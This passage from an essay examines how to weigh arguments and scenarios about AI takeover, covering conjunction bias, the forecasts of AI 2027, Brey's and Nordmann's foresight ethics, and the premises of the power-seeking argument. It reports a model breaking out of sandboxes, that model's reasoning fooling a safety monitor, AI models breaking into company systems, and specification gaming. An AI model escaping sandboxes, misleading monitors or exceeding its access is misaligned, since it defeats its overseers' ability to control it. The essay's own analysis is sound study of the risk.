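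Defenders of this argument say that safe and dangerous systems would both behave well, so they can't treat reckless behavior as evidence of a patient schemer. Mythos 5 worked for hours without trying to hide its actions, and a system waiting for the right moment would have been more careful. The incidents are stronger evidence that developers can miss serious problems. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave it no warning of misalignment this severe, and that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

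People can agree on every number here and still draw different conclusions. Suppose two people initially think a future system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and both expect a safe one to pass a given test 90% of the time. One expects a dangerous system to pass 20% of the time, because its bad tendencies would show. The other expects it to pass 80% of the time, because it would recognize the test or have nothing to gain yet from behaving badly. After the system passes, the first should be about 82% confident that it is safe, and the second about 53%.

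Amodei's view that models are mixtures of humanlike traits fits the first set of expectations, since a mixture should sometimes show its bad traits. Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's views fit the second, because they expect the dangerous kind of goal-seeking to appear mainly in systems more capable than any tested so far. A test that models couldn't distinguish from ordinary work would bring the two estimates closer, but it couldn't show how a system would act if it had a chance of success that no current model has.

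## What does adding a detailed scenario do to the case?

No experiment can yet test an AI takeover, so writers often describe one in a scenario. Each detail they add makes the scenario less probable, because every part of it has to happen, but detail also tends to make a scenario easier to believe.

### Eight steps and ten routes

Suppose a takeover story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, even though every step is likely.

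Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 40%. A skeptic could rightly call each route improbable, and the risk would still be about 40%. Proving one route impossible would lower it only to about 37%.

Both figures change if the steps or routes depend on each other, although the 17% still holds if each step's estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are. Someone who estimates each step on its own can't simply multiply the results. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to turn out easy or hard to align, and each step has a 95% chance if alignment is hard and a 65% chance if it's easy. The average is still 80%, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together. Similarly, each of the ten routes might have a 10% chance if alignment is hard and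 no chance if it's easy.

| | Independent | Shared cause | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, each 80% on average: chance that all happen | 17% | 35% | 0% and 80% |
| Ten routes, each 5% on average: chance that at least one happens | 40% | 33% | 5% and 50% |

A shared cause makes a long story more probable and lowers the total risk from a long list of routes. Takeover stories nearly always share a cause, because they need a capable system with a badly wrong goal, so good evidence that training works would make all of them less likely. Ten stories that differ only in which company the AI breaks into are closer to one route than to ten.

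The probability of a scenario sets a minimum for the total risk. If a takeover that begins with a particular cyberattack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the risk of takeover is at least one in a thousand, but it could be 1% or 90%. A scenario with no impossible step is evidence that a catastrophe is possible, which matters to anyone who thought it wasn't. To estimate the total risk, people also have to consider other routes, including those nobody has thought of. Hearing a new story should raise their estimate only if they hadn't already allowed for something like it.

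### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people readily break the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

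Some of the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Rating each statement separately makes that reading less natural, so Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each one on a nine-point scale. 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

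Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the case of AI. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their estimates averaged 2.2%. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their estimates averaged 3.1%. That July, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

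No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Reading about an invasion of Poland may have made the second group's estimate too high. Or the first group's estimate may have been too low because they overlooked a real way for relations to break down, which the story brought to mind. Tversky and Kahneman lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that people naturally judge how likely the break would be if Russia invaded, and that this much higher number raises their estimate for both events together.

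Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might find by probability. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the possibility included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. A motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The paperclip story seems to supply such a motive. Most people asked why a machine would kill everyone would probably think of hatred first, and a shortage of metal is less obvious but still makes sense. The motive could be correct, but it can also make the killing feel more probable than the argument justifies.

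Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but, contrary to the study's hypothesis, didn't predict a better season record. Asking people to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment, which suggests the effect came from how easily they could picture the event rather than from any reasons they found for it.

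Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from overrating scenarios they imagine in detail, and may even make the problem worse. The political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, on Bet On It, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a 30% estimate to 19%. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

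Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually predict better, but foxes who specialized in the topic were the most misled by this exercise. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities. Someone who has just read several vivid accounts of AI takeover can at least check that their probabilities add up to 100% across all the outcomes, including the dull ones.

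Yudkowsky has warned about this effect too. His September 2007 post *Burdensome Details*, reproduced on Read the Sequences, describes the experiments on conjunctions. His advice, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details*, is to feel each added detail driving the probability of a claim down towards zero. One reader suggested in a discussion of the post that detail persuades us because it is often a good sign in testimony, since a witness who can give the time and place of an event is more likely to be telling the truth. But someone who describes the future hasn't witnessed it, so their details can't be a sign that they are telling the truth.

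In another post that autumn, Yudkowsky complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. A writer chose what happens in a film. The film can still influence which possibilities people consider first, even if they don't believe it. The same is true of the paperclip maximizer and of a film in which the robots turn out to be friendly.

### Do stories about AI risk change opinion?

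The largest relevant experiments used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

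Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. People in every group still thought immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were more likely than catastrophe. Their main conclusion was that the headlines didn't consistently distract people from those harms.

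Stories about AI risk can move opinion, but probably not very far. The study can't show what detail adds, because none of the participants read a long scenario. A better test would tell two groups about the same outcome, such as people losing control of AI by 2035, and give only one group a detailed account of how it happens.

Some evidence suggests that stories about extinction are a poor way to get the public involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these stories have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. But a story that fails to mobilize the public can still strongly influence the few researchers and officials who take it seriously.

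### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help people set limits on its probability, but that relying mainly on them to judge probability could be highly misleading. They also noticed that scenarios favor the success of a plan over its failure, since success is a single sequence of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Scenarios therefore make both an AI's clever plan and a company's plan to keep its AI under control look too likely to succeed.

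Writing a scenario can also expose gaps in the case. It's easy to write that an AI "gains control" without knowing how it would pay for anything or what governments would be doing meanwhile. Someone who has to describe events month by month will notice what they don't know, and critics can challenge the details they choose.

Tetlock came to think that scenarios and forecasts work better together. In an article quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic write that scenarios are often too broad to be useful, and forecasts too narrow. They suggest writing several scenarios, then forecasting specific events that would indicate which one is coming true.

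### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and soon become superintelligent. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers.

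Kokotajlo and colleagues called their scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they also described it as one of many possible futures. These descriptions are consistent, because the most likely of many paths can still be improbable. The group wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and started again, and say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They also planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

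Kokotajlo had some record as a forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is impressive, but Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember a scenario that proved accurate.

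Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction of the date. In November 2025, its authors added a note that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives after 2027, and the median is 2029.

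When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, the press treated it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of substantial errors in such articles, including one in the *Guardian*. The press was partly right, since Kokotajlo had said that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that the group's timelines were a bit longer than before. But the group's timelines already extended past 2027 when the scenario came out.

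The forecasts then moved the other way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most other predictions were on track. At that pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario puts in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

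By August, the group put the pace at 70–90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also listed failures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Their biggest error was predicting a rise in a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which had not risen at all. They also admitted "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. People disagree strongly about how much that trend will speed up, which can lead to very different dates.

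Then in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speedup of AI research five months ahead of the scenario. This was based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. All of the forecasters now expect that sometime in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows development.

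Because the scenario made specific predictions, its authors and critics could find mistakes in it and compare the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. An argument without dates or quantities can't be checked this way.

However, nearly everything the group has graded concerns how capable AI is, how fast it improves and how people respond. None of it tests whether the AI would turn on people, as it does in the darker ending. Suppose four of the eight steps in the earlier example have now happened. The chance of the whole story rises from 17% to 41%, but only if each of the remaining four steps really has an 80% chance. If those are the steps about misaligned goals and takeover, a critic who gives each a 20% chance should put the whole story at 0.16%, and nothing that has happened so far shows that the critic is wrong.

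*AI 2027* may also affect what it predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and several of its authors have since published *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopt the proposal, the timing in *AI 2027* will turn out wrong partly because of its authors' influence. Since August, the group has specified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable, but it means nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly if development slows for reasons other than technical limits.

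### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a takeover story for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has long argued that we can expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity even if we can't predict how. He compares this to playing a top chess engine. You can't predict its moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does, but you can be almost certain that it will win.

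The comparison to a chess engine is a good answer to someone who rejects the conclusion just because each particular story is far-fetched. An engine can win in an enormous number of ways, and although each exact sequence of moves is extremely unlikely, their combined probability makes a win nearly certain.

The confidence comes from a great many games, though. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

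Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, the Elo formula gives a player with a 400-point rating lead an expected score of 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead 99%. People trust the formula because it has fitted the results of real games reasonably well. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity.

The record from games also has exceptions. A strong grandmaster would normally beat the best chess engine if the engine had to start without its queen, so a large advantage in skill doesn't always make up for a bad position. An AI that depends on people for computers and electricity might also start in a bad position, although people keep giving AI systems more access and responsibility. And in 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine used a weakness found by another computer program to win 14 of 15 games against a program that was stronger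 than any human professional. People relying on that program's record against ordinary opponents would have confidently predicted that it would win.

Defenders can reply that humanity can't count on finding such a weakness, or on having several games in which to look for one. They can also point to smaller contests, such as the incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Those incidents are evidence of skill at one kind of task, but defeating humanity would take skill at many kinds, against opponents who could respond.

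The chess comparison supports only the premise that a hostile AI could succeed. We know before a game that the engine will try to beat us, because its programmers built it to do that. Whether a powerful AI would work against us depends on what its training produced, and chess games provide no evidence about that.

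## What do foresight methods ask of a claim about the future?

Ethicists of technology regularly have to judge things that don't exist yet. Early on, developers can still change a technology's design, but nobody knows much about its effects. Once it is in wide use, ethicists will know what it does, but by then companies may have spent billions on it and people may depend on it. Specialists call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Ethicists who start early have to decide which claims about the future deserve their time.

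Early guesses can be badly wrong. Floridi and Strait (2020) recall in *Ethical Foresight Analysis* that people at first expected telephones to be used mainly for broadcasting music. Wrong guesses can also be expensive. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald describes a nuclear reactor at Kalkar in Germany that cost about seven billion marks and was part of a plan for almost unlimited energy. The builders finished it in 1987, but Germans had turned against nuclear power, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster, and the plant never produced electricity.

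### Brey's three levels

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2012) presents his method, anticipatory technology ethics. For Brey, the central problem is that we don't know the future, so we don't know which ethical issues will arise. He wants ethicists neither to speculate idly nor to conclude that they can say nothing. He therefore bases ethical analysis on sound forecasting and on futures studies, the study of which futures are possible or probable. Ethicists then compare the forecasts with a list of values, such as privacy and justice, to find possible problems, and judge how serious each one is.

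They do this at three levels. Nuclear power shows how the levels differ:

| Level | What ethicists examine | Nuclear example | Main source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The techniques themselves, apart from any product | Nuclear power produces radioactive waste, whatever the reactor looks like | Engineers |
| Artifact | A type of product or procedure | A reactor can have an accident that a smoke detector using the same physics can't | Forecasts of what people will build |
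| Application | A particular use, in a particular place | A company builds a reactor near a town and ignores the residents' concerns | Forecasts of who will use it, where and how |

The technology level needs the least forecasting. Brey thinks engineers can usually tell ethicists what they need to know about a technology, without separate futures studies. For example, people could know that nuclear reactors would produce waste without predicting which ones would sell. But ethicists who stop at this level will miss most of the issues, and Brey warns that the ones they find aren't necessarily the most important. He thinks the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy probably matter more than any general objection to nuclear technology.

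This exemption from forecasting is also narrower than it looks. Brey includes at the technology level the risk that a technology will lead to dangerous products. His example is the early debate about whether to develop nuclear technology at all, since someone might build a bomb. Physicists could say that a bomb was possible, but whether a government would build and use one was a political question. Floridi and Strait's example of work at this level is a 2017 survey of experts on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which is a forecast.

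For artifacts and applications, Brey tells ethicists to start with existing forecasts and then consult experts, including historians, sociologists and people who know the market. Ethicists may even take ideas from science fiction, as long as they then check whether those ideas are feasible and plausible.

The Delphi method is a common way to consult experts. A facilitator sends questions to a panel, summarizes the anonymous answers and the reasons for them, and lets the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity stops a forceful or famous expert from swaying the rest. Floridi and Strait warn that the process can still turn into groupthink if some experts understand the technology in a fundamentally different way from others.

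### How well do the methods predict?

Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, admits that foresight studies "have often been completely off" and that nobody has yet thoroughly tested the current methods. He expects these methods to work better over one to five years than over thirty. For example, if several firms are developing household robots that store personal information, we can be fairly confident that such robots will soon create privacy risks. But he thinks we probably can't know reliably whether robots will have superhuman intelligence and consciousness within thirty years.

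Most foresight analysts now describe possible or plausible futures instead of predicting one. Brey calls a future plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. This approach is more modest than prediction, but it makes the methods harder to test, so analysts who want anyone to check their record have to give probabilities. Suppose an analyst lists 50 plausible developments and five of them happen. That is the expected number if "plausible" meant a chance of about 10%, but readers who took it to mean about 50% would have expected 25.

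*What is anticipatory ethics about?*, a blog post from HLRS, a supercomputing center in Stuttgart, goes further and argues that the methods are no better than chance. It points out that anticipating unintended consequences often requires two forecasts, one of the consequence and one of its ethical effects, which is riskier than making one. The post is correct that Brey doesn't measure how well any method performs. But it gives no measurements either, so it seems safer to say that nobody knows whether the methods are better than chance.

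Floridi and Strait conclude that ethical foresight tends to fail when people do it only once, because the facts keep changing. Brey describes a proposal by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel to rely less on foresight and treat each new technology as an experiment on society. Developers would introduce it gradually, tell people about the risks, contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can and learn as they go. This is sensible when people can survive and correct the first mistakes, but much less helpful when the first mistake might be irreversible.

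### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticizes a way of reasoning from claims about the future that he found in debates about human enhancement and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. His concern arises even before anyone asks how accurate a claim is. A writer starts with an "if", such as a machine that can read thoughts from the brain, then discusses what would follow, such as the loss of privacy, and says that the problem demands attention now. By this point the writer has dropped the "if", and readers are treating a mere possibility as something that is on its way.

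The original conditional may be true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will build such a machine within 30 years, and a 90% chance that governments would abuse it if someone did. The chance of abuse is then 0.9%, but readers who have spent an hour reading about the abuse will probably remember the 90%.

In Nordmann's example, it is legitimate to say that if people could conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Without the "if", anyone who questions the research is treated as already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

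He also quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had sped up from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, at "a similar rate of progress" they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the minutes don't define a similar rate. If the devices gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters. If they became 20 times as fast every four years, they would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute, or nearly 180,000 letters. Neither projection is close to the speed of speech, which is roughly 700 letters a minute, and the second is absurdly high.

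Nordmann contrasts such cases with global warming. People looked for evidence that the warming was real, and then for ways to slow it, instead of starting with a debate about the ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom is less convincing. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a "big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accuses him of treating two outcomes as equally probable just because neither is certain. That would be a mistake, but Bostrom claimed only that we shouldn't take the absence of such AI for granted. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" in 2007, which is much harder to do now that AI systems can break into real companies' networks.

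Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on incredible futures is taken from present problems. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, give the example of deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and personalities. They say specialists in the ethics of nanotechnology mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation while discussing machines that read minds.

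### Roache's reply and Grunwald's middle position

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on the issues that are most valuable to address, which may not be the most current or most likely. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable.

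Suppose one problem is certain, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising but would be 100,000 times as bad. The expected harm from the unlikely problem is 100 times as great. If an hour's work would remove the same fraction of either, ethicists should spend the hour on the unlikely one. But early work on that problem may be less effective, because nobody knows what form it will take. If the work is 100 times less effective, the two problems deserve equal attention.

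Nordmann and Rip also weigh trade-offs, since they complain that speculation takes attention from more pressing questions. So the disagreement is largely about how likely and how bad the speculative outcomes are, and how much anyone can do about them in advance. Roache seems right that a general rule against speculation is a mistake. But her argument depends on the quality of the estimates people put into it, and Nordmann has shown how easily a vivid "then" could distort them.

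Armin Grunwald, who studies the effects of technology on society, takes a middle position. Grunwald thinks it would be wrong to ignore speculative futures, because they influence opinion and research funding even when they are impossible. In 1986 Eric Drexler imagined a machine that could build almost any object atom by atom, including steak from grass and water. Grunwald considers this idea scientifically refuted, but says it helped bring about public funding for nanotechnology in the United States.

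But Grunwald sets two conditions. People who discuss a speculative future must make clear what kind of knowledge, if any, supports each part of it. They also shouldn't present the discussion as applied ethics, which gives advice about actual decisions. He calls such discussion "explorative philosophy" instead. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that idealized examples of technology can produce only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations.

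To show what supports a claim about the future, Grunwald separates its ingredients. The claim that robots will care for most old people at home by 2050, for example, includes present knowledge about what robots can do and an estimate, based on present knowledge, of how many old people there will be. It may also contain a value judgment that people ought to grow old at home, an assumption that health insurance will keep working as it does now, a supposition that no government will ban the robots, and a utopian hope that nobody will be lonely. Someone who doubts the claim can then say which part they doubt.

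Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies to Nordmann that people imagine futures to plan a route to a goal, to explore alternatives, or to learn from existing visions about the people who promote them, as well as to predict. An exploratory scenario can succeed without coming true if it leads people to better decisions. Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to people who claim to know what is coming, although someone who begins by exploring can easily end up predicting.

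### Six working standards

These writers don't share a checklist, but their work supports at least six standards for a claim about the future. The forecast about spelling devices shows what each one involves:

1. *State the assumptions.* The minutes should have said whether progress would add to the speed or multiply it.
2. *Be internally consistent.* A forecast that everyone will have a brain implant can't also assume that surgeons will give implants only to paralyzed patients.
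3. *Consider alternatives.* Progress might have stopped at ten letters a minute, or another technology might have made the devices unnecessary. Grunwald accepts that keeping several futures open takes more time and effort.
4. *Start from present knowledge.* Two measurements four years apart are a weak basis for a forecast 14 years ahead. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller value imagination in futures research, but say that without justification from facts it is "like flesh without bones".
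5. *Invite outside challenge.* Nordmann and Rip complain that hardly anyone has a reason to check promises about new technology. Floridi and Strait add that companies have reasons to avoid outside scrutiny, which is slow and expensive and may expose their secrets.
6. *State the purpose.* Grunwald cites Rachel Carson's 1962 warning of a "Silent Spring", in which pesticides would have killed the birds. Judged as a prediction, it failed. It succeeded as a warning, because it led to restrictions on the pesticide DDT.

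How strictly to apply the standards depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to show that an outcome could happen needs a consistent description of it and some knowledge of what is physically possible. If they want a government to spend money on preventing it, they should meet all six standards.

A claim can fail several of these standards and still turn out nearly right. In 2023, two American teams reported brain implants that let paralyzed patients communicate through a computer at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast in the minutes was therefore only slightly too optimistic. But nobody in 2006 had good reason to rely on it, because the same two measurements could just as easily have supported a forecast of 22 letters a minute.

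## Do the same standards apply to an argument that tells no story?

The forecast about spelling devices specified a speed and a year, so it's easy to see how the six standards apply to it. The five-premise argument for AI risk specifies neither, so its defenders could fairly ask why anyone should treat it as a forecast.

They argue that we judge a derivation by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows, which doesn't require a panel of forecasters. A claim about all goals, or about every strong optimizer, also doesn't describe a particular future. Engineers know that any bridge will collapse under a load greater than its strength, without having to predict the traffic on a single bridge. Similarly, a claim about what an agent with almost any goal would have reason to do could be true even if nobody ever builds such an agent.

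The opposite case rests on what the argument concludes. An engineer who says that a certain bridge will probably collapse by 2040 has to predict its traffic, and can't derive that prediction from a theorem about loads. People who argue that AI could take control of the future usually want a government or a company to act. To justify that, they have to claim something about what is likely to happen, and their premises can't support such a claim unless at least one of them is about the future.

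A more abstract argument still relies on a forecast. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an essay by Alex Flint that argues for taking AI risk seriously from four premises, none about goals or optimization: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated companies pursuing profit increase the risk, and prudence requires precaution. The first premise is a forecast. The second generalizes from history and is hard to check for humanity as a whole, which has survived every shift so far.

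### The premises one at a time

Each side is right about some of the premises, because the six standards demand different things of different kinds of claim.

| Standard | Premise 2: almost any capability can go with almost any goal (conceptual) | Premise 4: most goals favor gaining resources and avoiding interference (a theorem, in its formal version) | Premise 3: training doesn't reliably give the intended goal (empirical) | Premises 1 and 5: people will build capable agents, which could defeat human resistance (forecasts) |
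|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | Define "intelligence" and "goal" | List them, and say which ones real systems meet | Say which systems and training methods it covers | Say what companies, governments and rival AIs are doing |
| Be internally consistent | Essential: a contradiction refutes it | Essential: a valid proof settles it | Necessary, but shows little | Necessary, but shows little |
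| Consider alternatives | Look for goals that no capable agent could have | Try other ways of counting goals and outcomes | Look for successes, and for other causes of each failure | Consider AI that stalls, remains a tool or has equal rivals |
| Start from present knowledge | Not needed | Needed only to apply the result | Essential | Essential, but never enough |
| Invite outside challenge | From philosophers | From anyone who can check the proof | From testers with access to the models | From forecasters and experts on security and government |
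| State the purpose | To show what is possible | To show what follows from the assumptions | To show how often training fails | To help people decide what to do |

Premise 1 is about people's choices as much as about technology. Tarsney doesn't think a very capable AI obviously has to be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that carries out long plans alone can replace human workers. The evidence for this is now strong. In the security exercises of 2026, Claude models pursued a single objective for up to 34 hours of active work. We can still only forecast how much more capable such systems will become.

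Premise 2 has to be consistent, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks the case for AI risk contradicts itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning as numbered premises. One is that people imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that code bugs or blind rule-following would derail it. A real contradiction would refute Premise 2 without any evidence about the future. But a machine could, without contradiction, understand what people want and pursue a different goal.

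Premise 3 looks like a claim about the present, and much of the evidence for it is solid. Thorstad describes a system that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He objects that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of failure the argument requires. Anyone who uses these cases to draw conclusions about systems that nobody has built yet is extrapolating, so the standards for forecasts apply.

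The same standards also apply to good news. The rate of sandbox-breaking fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If it fell again by the same factor, it would be about 0.25%. Relying on that number would mean extrapolating from two measurements, as in the workshop minutes.

The formal version of premise 4 needs a forecast only when someone uses it to predict behavior. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice that can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. In the first option, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a 1/3 chance. In the second, the agent picks a favorite, which then has a 1/2 chance, while the others have a 1/6 chance each. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, an agent that likes every outcome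 but one expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. To predict the choice, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can learn that only from evidence about real systems.

Premise 5 is a forecast that is easily mistaken for a definition. "A sufficiently powerful AI would overcome human resistance" can't be false if "sufficiently powerful" means powerful enough to overcome it. But the forecast then moves to premise 1, which has to mean that people will build an AI that powerful. The word "permanently" in the conclusion needs support too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis, calls for an explanation of why people would lose both meaningful control over their lives and every realistic means of getting it back.

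### Is power-seeking like nuclear waste?

Defenders might hope to avoid much of this forecasting by making their claims about optimization at what Brey calls the technology level, where engineers' knowledge is usually enough. For example, every nuclear reactor produces radioactive waste because the waste comes from splitting atoms. If power-seeking came from optimization in the same way, they could raise the problem without knowing which AI products would sell.

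The comparison is only partly right. Developers use much the same training techniques for a program that spots tumors in photographs, which makes no plans, as for an agent that runs a business. Power-seeking would be a feature of one type of product, namely agents with ambitious goals and enough access to pursue them. That puts it at Brey's artifact level, where he does ask for forecasts. He allows that the technology and artifact levels blend when the product defines the technology, as with fuel cells, so someone could reply that building agents is a technology in its own right. Premise 3 is a better candidate for the technology level, because a flaw in training could affect every system trained that way.

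Even if the claims do belong there, two problems remain. Brey's advice to ask the engineers works well when engineers agree, as physicists did about nuclear waste, but AI researchers disagree about what ethicists would be asking them. Amodei and Byrnes, for example, disagree about whether very capable systems will be ruthless.

The other problem is that a hazard identified at this level may turn out to be large or small. People could know that reactors would produce waste without knowing how much, or whether governments would store it safely. Brey criticizes ETICA, an earlier method for judging new information technologies, partly because many of its analyses stuck to general properties and looked at only a few types of robot in detail. An argument about optimizers in general has the same limitation. It can give people a reason to look for power-seeking in the systems they build, but they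 can't use it to predict how much they'll find.

### Losing the "if" without a story

Nordmann criticized writers who drop the "if" from claims about imagined inventions, but a writer can make the same mistake without describing any event:

1. If an agent's goal were a random draw from all possible goals, the agent would probably resist shutdown.
2. Most possible agents would resist shutdown.
3. Advanced AI will resist shutdown by default.

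The first sentence is a conditional and may well be true. In the second, the only trace of the random draw is the word "most", and what is true of most agents depends on how we count them. The third is a prediction about real machines, and nothing in the first two supports it. This shift from a conditional to a prediction may be harder to notice here than in a story, where the dates and invented names remind readers that somebody made it up.

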